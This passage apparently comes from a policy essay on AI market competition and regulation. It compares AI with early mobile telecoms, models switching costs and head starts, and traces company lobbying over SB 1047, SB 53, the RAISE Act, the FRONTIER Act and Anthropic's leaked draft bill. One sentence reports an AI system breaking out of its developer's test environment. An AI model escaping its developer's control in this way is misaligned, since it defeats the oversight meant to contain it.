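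Early operators could delay these remedies. The Turkish market had only two operators for years, and one case study in Muck's review concludes that the leader, Turkcell, strategically delayed rules on roaming, connection fees and portability. Another attributes Turkcell's position mostly to good management and its competitors' mistakes.

The early operators' advantage shrank over time. *Declining first-mover advantage in mobile telecommunications markets* (2014) found that longer experience in the market still raised an operator's share and profits, but by less and less, especially in the late 2000s. Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2015), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, studied 65 companies in 19 European markets between 1998 and 2008 and found that market growth and breaks in technology both weakened the first companies' lead. Mobile operators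 faced a break in technology about once a decade, whereas leading AI developers replace their main product several times a year.

### How firmly AI customers are held

Market shares have shifted much faster in AI than they did among telephone companies. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent. Menlo has an interest in the result, but Anthropic's later lead over OpenAI in total sales also suggests a shift toward Anthropic.

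In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11 percent of businesses had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same company and 23 percent had changed nothing. Market shares could still shift because the market was growing so fast. Menlo estimated that business spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Most of the mid-2025 spending was new, and it went to whichever company looked best at the time, much as a late mobile operator grew by selling people their first phone.

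AI customers can also use several suppliers at once. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology chiefs for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (2025) and found that 37 percent used five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier. A newcomer can start with one task, such as summarizing documents, while the customer keeps its old supplier for everything else.

| What ties the customer | Mobile phone in the 1990s | AI model today |
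|---|---|---|
| Contract | One or two years | Usually a month for individuals, often a year or more for companies |
| What the customer loses by leaving | Phone number | Saved conversations, the assistant's memory of the user, custom training |
| Work needed to move | Telling friends and clients | Rewriting instructions, reconnecting software, testing again |
| Price depends on who else uses it | Often | Rarely |
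| Two suppliers at once | Awkward | Common |

Switching from one AI model to another may be getting harder. Burnat and Davidson (*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, 2026) point out that a company builds its workflows, custom training, prompt libraries and other software around a particular model. Several technology chiefs told Andreessen Horowitz that switching had become harder as they gave AI agents longer sequences of tasks, because a small change in one step can spoil the rest.

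Suppose a company pays Alder $1 million a year, and Birch offers an equally good model for 20 percent less. Switching would cost $150,000 in engineers' time, which the company would recover in nine months. By then Alder may have cut its price or released something better, so the company might reasonably stay. If the company's software could already send requests to any model, switching might cost only $30,000, which it would recover in less than two months.

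In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) describes a growing number of tools, including LiteLLM and LangChain, and expects them to lower switching costs over time. They help less when a product depends on one model's special features or on custom training.

The resale that helped late cellular companies also has a parallel in AI. Cursor, a coding-tool startup, sold access to other companies' models before it released its own, Composer, in October 2025. But no general rule obliges Alder to supply a competitor. In Besanson's model, a developer that sells both a model and its own app gives competing apps slower or poorer service when the customers it wins this way are worth more than the access fees it loses. The incentive is weaker when competitors can easily switch to another model. Besanson sees the highest risk at Google and OpenAI, and some at Anthropic, whose coding tool competes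 with products built on Anthropic's models. These rankings rest on rough assumptions and do not show that any of the companies has given competitors worse service.

Governments could also make it easier for customers to leave. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, cloud providers can't require more than two months' notice from departing customers, and from January 2027 they can't charge for switching. The Act probably covers many AI services sold through the cloud. It can make a supplier hand over a customer's files, but it can't make instructions written for one model work equally well on another. Burnat and Davidson argue that easier switching also has a safety benefit, because a supplier takes complaints about harm more seriously when the customer can leave. In their worked example, which uses invented numbers, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers the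 probability of harm from 37 to 27 percent.

Consumers' habits may be harder to change than companies' software. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, yet Google's Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May to 650 million in October. Google could offer Gemini to people who already used its phones and search engine, as Cosmote could sell through its parent's shops, but a startup has no similar way to reach customers.

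### Three months behind in the laboratory

Followers' models are only months behind the leaders'. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months in early December 2026. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

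A three-month technical lag can still mean a much longer commercial one. The follower's model is as good as the one the leader sold three months earlier, but customers compare it with what the leader sells now. If both keep improving at the same speed, the follower never has the best model overall, so it has to win on price, privacy or a particular task. Potential customers also have to notice it, check its security and do the work of switching, and some American companies won't use a Chinese model at all.

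The benchmark gap is still useful for judging a rule. If the follower had to put each release through a 30-day review and the leader did not, a three-month lag would grow to four months.

### How long a head start would have to be

The telephone studies suggest counting the customers who choose a supplier during the head start and how many of them later remain with it. Suppose that AI spending doubles every year, which is slower growth than in Menlo's figures, and that 11 percent of customers change supplier each year. Suppose also that a rule keeps Birch out of the market entirely for a time, that Birch would otherwise have won one in five new customers, and that all customers spend the same amount.

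| Head start | Customers gained during it and kept for a year, as a share of the market then | Birch's loss of market share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| 3 months | 7% | 1.4 points |
| 6 months | 13% | 2.6 points |
| 1 year | 22% | 4.5 points |
| 2 years | 33% | 6.7 points |

These losses then shrink by more than half every year, as the market doubles and some customers leave. With a one-month head start, the loss would nearly disappear within two years. With a one-year head start, Birch would still be about one point short three years after it started selling. If spending grew by only 10 percent a year, the remaining loss would take more than three years to halve.

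By this estimate, a head start in AI matters much only if it lasts about a year and keeps the newcomer from selling anything. A federal review takes about a month, which is too short unless only newcomers face it, and face it every time. The EU's two-year delay for older models is long enough, but it doesn't stop Birch from selling.

Shorter periods could matter where customers make long commitments. If a government department signs a five-year contract with a competitor during the month Birch is waiting for clearance, Birch loses that customer for five years. Similarly, it loses a hospital for ten years if the hospital buys a competitor's diagnostic system and keeps it that long. Officials could avoid much of this harm with little difficulty by delaying large purchases until a company already under review has its answer.

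## Who asks for AI rules, and when

The dispute between AT&T and its would-be competitors over cellular licenses helped determine the rule's content and timing. AI companies now lobby over the laws that will apply to them, so they are partly responsible for when those laws pass.

### Two theories of regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so an industry gains more if the government keeps newcomers out, holds back substitute products or fixes prices. In return, politicians get votes and money. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since Congress created the board in 1938.

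Customers rarely fight rules that benefit a few companies at their expense. If a rule costs 100 million people $5 each and gives five companies $100 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists, but almost no customers will write a letter to save $5.

The rival theory is that governments regulate when the public is frightened, as Congress did with drugs after the thalidomide scandal. Under this theory, companies mostly resist a new law and try to soften it if they can't stop it.

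| | If industry seeks the rule | If the rule follows public alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Leading companies, especially those that already do what it requires | Campaigners, voters and lawmakers |
| Opponents | Startups and their investors | Most of the companies it covers |
| Timing | When newcomers are about to catch up | Soon after an accident or scandal |
| Content | Fixed costs and licenses that also bind newcomers | Duties aimed at the feared harm, heaviest for the largest companies |

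In the entry model, a company that already meets a rule has the most reason to support it. The late law for every firm leaves each of the four survivors with 0.8 after paying to comply. But if Alder has already done the required work for its own reasons, the law adds no cost and Alder keeps the full 5.8, compared with 4 without the law.

Today's AI rules cost far less, so Alder has less to gain. On the earlier estimates, the FRONTIER Act's middle tier has about a 2 percent chance of keeping out one firm in five. Losing a competitor would raise Alder's earnings by 44 percent, so its expected gain is about 0.9 percent of earnings. Complying would cost it at most 0.1 percent of its spending. A purely selfish leader should therefore mildly favor the bill. If the missing competitor would have been only a tenth as important as the model assumes, the gain and the cost roughly cancel.

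### What the companies supported

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to The Verge Today, OpenAI wrote to the legislature that the bill would hamper the industry's growth, while Anthropic eventually backed it.

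| Company | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, signed 2025) | FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance | Praised the signed law in 2026 | Called an earlier draft a productive step |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then backed it | Supported | Worried about the first version, welcomed the signed law | Circulated its own draft |
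| Google | Opposed | Its trade association wanted changes | Trade groups opposed the first version | Its AI chief proposed an industry-run regulator that month |
| Meta | Opposed | Its trade association wanted changes | Trade groups opposed the first version | Its chief executive reportedly criticized the idea of a national AI regulator |
| Startups and investors | Many founders and Andreessen Horowitz opposed | Andreessen Horowitz liked the allowances for startups but not the rules on development | Andreessen Horowitz opposed | Andreessen Horowitz published its own plan for a federal law |

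A trade group's position may not match every member's, so the Google and Meta entries for the two state laws are weaker evidence than a signed letter would be.

The simple version of Stigler's theory doesn't fit SB 1047, because three of the four leading companies fought the bill. A more careful version fits better. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leaders and few of the companies chasing them, and the leaders had nothing to gain from it. But this version can't easily explain the position of Anthropic, which the bill would have covered in full, or of Elon Musk, who backed the bill in August 2024 when his company xAI, founded the year before, was still trying to catch up.

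Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's criticism of the first version of New York's RAISE Act also fits the theory poorly. He said in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies, which a company hoping to entrench itself would have had no reason to complain about.

### How lobbying changed SB 53

California's second attempt passed the state senate 37 to 0, and lawmakers then weakened it to satisfy opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in September 2025. Among other things, lawmakers

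- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers
- let companies keep their assessments of internal risks out of public view.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including Google's and Meta's trade association, said they would oppose it unless lawmakers changed it further.

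None of these changes made things harder for Birch. The higher revenue threshold exempts it for longer, and the others mostly reduce the burden on companies already above the threshold. Industry did influence the rules, but the result was the weak rules that Rajan predicts, not the barriers that Callander predicts.

Compliance details can still favor companies that came early. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had done both. Birch could sign the European code, but for a federal agreement it would need an agency with the time and interest to negotiate. In the same letter, OpenAI asked the state to exempt smaller developers from duties that larger ones can better afford, which would have removed most of this problem.

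### Support for one national rule

OpenAI's position has changed considerably. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and the company opposed SB 1047 a year later. In March 2025 it proposed that companies voluntarily let the government review their models in return for protection from liability, including from state rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had not acted recklessly and had published safety reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the shield would cover only models trained with more than $100 million of computing.

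By that summer OpenAI was asking for binding duties. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs its global affairs, made the company's case for independent audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protection. He praised the California, New York and Illinois laws for matching one another, and warned that differing state laws would drain money from startups in particular. He also wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

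Nearly every company proposes a single set of national rules, including Andreessen Horowitz in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. This suggests a third explanation, that companies ask for a mild federal law because they expect harsher or more numerous state laws without one. That would explain why OpenAI's interest in federal rules grew as states began to act. This motive is self-interested, but having one set of rules also helps newcomers, since a startup with one lawyer saves more from it than a company with a hundred.

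Public alarm explains some of the timing, but it seems to speed up bills that other people have already written. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it the week after an AI system broke out of its developer's test environment (the same week, by one sponsor's account), and Representative Erin Houchin cited the incident in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But the sponsors had already published a draft in June, and California and New York had passed their laws without any AI disaster.

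Campaigners changed that bill too. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because it would have overridden too many state laws. Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors narrowed that provision during seven weeks of consultation and that the group then endorsed the bill. The trade group TechNet welcomed the conversation without endorsing the bill.

Two leading companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, disagreed about whether to have a regulator. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body like FINRA, the industry-run organization that polices American stockbrokers, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump the idea was flawed. They also point out that FINRA works under a government agency and enforces laws that Congress passed. Without that supervision, an industry-run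 body would come closest to what Stigler described, since the leading companies could write the entry requirements.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company had a reputation for wanting tough rules, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes several ways in which the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

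| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest developers? | Verifiers with a government license | Evaluators who register but need no license |
| How can the government stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Which state rules does it override? | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | The same, and states could not suspend a model over such risks |
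| Can officials set standards for the checkers? | Yes | No |

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would not have to defer to officials or evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

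*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

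An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the draft reflected proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would rewrite it. In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

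The leak embarrassed Anthropic, but the draft is poor evidence that the company was trying to keep newcomers out. Unlicensed evaluators would be cheaper for Birch, and easier to find, than the few licensed verifiers it might have to wait for under the FRONTIER Act. A court hearing protects a startup from arbitrary officials at least as much as it protects Anthropic, which had reason to want one after the government forced its models off the market in June. The threshold of 10^25 operations, which Sacks attacked, is the part most likely to hurt newcomers. For the public, the worst feature may be that the draft would block stronger state rules and leave federal officials unable to tighten the federal ones.

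In June Anthropic had asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law (The American Bazaar, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The draft was technically consistent with that position, but its critics clearly didn't think its federal rules were rigorous.

### Joint limits and competition law

Amodei called in September for the leading companies to slow down together, which raised a different suspicion, that of collusion. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise not to build better models limits competition on quality, which customers care about as much as price. A safety motive may not make such a promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous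 buildings.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, quotes Amodei as writing that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions. David Sacks replied that the companies wanted to suspend competition law so they could form a cartel. Erickson adds that Amodei asked for audits, a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily, but did not mention liability, which grows with what a product does.

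The observation about liability and OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield both fit Stigler's theory. The cartel charge is weaker as long as developers outside the agreement can keep advancing. Suppose Alder and two other leaders agree to stop at a capability score of 156, and Birch doesn't sign. At the rates in the earlier example, Birch catches them in two years and then passes them. Such an agreement can entrench the leaders only if something also stops Birch, such as cloud companies refusing to rent chips to developers that haven't signed, or a law that applies the limit to everyone.

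Such a law would not need an exemption from competition law, because Congress can impose a limit directly and the Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to lobby together for laws that restrict competition. An exemption matters if companies want to agree among themselves before Congress acts. The government made the existing law harder to interpret when it withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), Andreessen Horowitz said that the uncertainty hurts startups most because they can't afford to have lawyers examine every joint project. It asked for clear exemptions that depend partly on the participants' market power.

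A narrow exemption could cover talks about safety limits with officials present, but not discussion of prices or customers. It could be open to any developer on the same terms and expire after a year or two. Officials would have to attend many meetings, and some useful agreements might come too late. Those drawbacks would be minor if the alternative were either no coordination or private deals between the three richest companies.

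### Self-interest or sincere concern

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence about its motives, because the company already published most of what the law requires. Suppose a sincerely worried company would support such a law 90 percent of the time and a purely selfish one 80 percent. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that Anthropic was sincere should then become only 53 percent confident. Support for a law that would burden the company is stronger evidence. If a sincere company would support it 60 percent of the time and a selfish one 10 percent, that confidence should rise to 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic's backing of SB 1047, or its request for a threshold that might cover more of its own models, probably deserves more weight than its support for SB 53.

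The same caution applies to Erickson's point that some of Anthropic's investors also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. Jaan Tallinn, one of those investors, funded work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. Someone might fund both a careful developer and its critics because they fear AI or because they want to protect an investment.

### Whether delay gives companies more influence

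Callander's theory predicts that an industry gains political power while the government waits. Money is the clearest example. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. That is more than OpenAI's total sales in 2022 and about 0.2 percent of its annual sales now.

Not all political spending on AI is on behalf of the leading companies. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before anyone else outside government when they consider moves on AI. The firm has invested in many startups and also holds a stake in OpenAI. Callander assumes that the first companies in a market are also the first in politics, but in this case a large investor provides some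 of the political influence that later companies would otherwise lack.

Expertise is another source of influence. Jason and Susan Yackee studied more than 30 American regulations and almost 1,700 public comments for *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), and found that agencies changed their final rules to suit business commenters but not others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture, meaning control of a regulator by the industry it oversees, is most likely where technology changes fast, officials know less than companies, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require corruption, since officials who don't understand a system ask the people who built it.

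Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried chiefly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, meaning that companies steer which problems lawmakers discuss. Interviews can't measure how often such influence occurs, but the experts' answers match what happened to SB 53.

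Waiting may make officials less dependent on a few companies for expertise. When Altman asked for licensing in May 2023, hardly anyone outside OpenAI had built a model as good as GPT-4. By late 2024 more than a dozen companies had, so officials had many more people to ask. The newest models are an exception, because companies keep some of them unreleased and only their staff know what those models can do. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems.

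Companies lobby over early rules too. While the EU was finishing its AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a Paris startup less than a year old, had argued for lighter rules with the help of a former French minister. The EU kept binding duties, but a newcomer had come close to removing them while few people outside the industry were following the details.

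More people now scrutinize proposed AI rules. Politico published Anthropic's draft on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday the company had promised to rewrite part of it. If a company had put similar wording into a bill in 2022, it might well have become law before anyone objected. Lawmakers could get some of this scrutiny at any date by publishing drafts early, recording which company proposed which clause, and hiring their own technical staff. Publishing every clause would slow negotiations and make some companies less frank, but that seems better than learning only later which company wrote an exemption.
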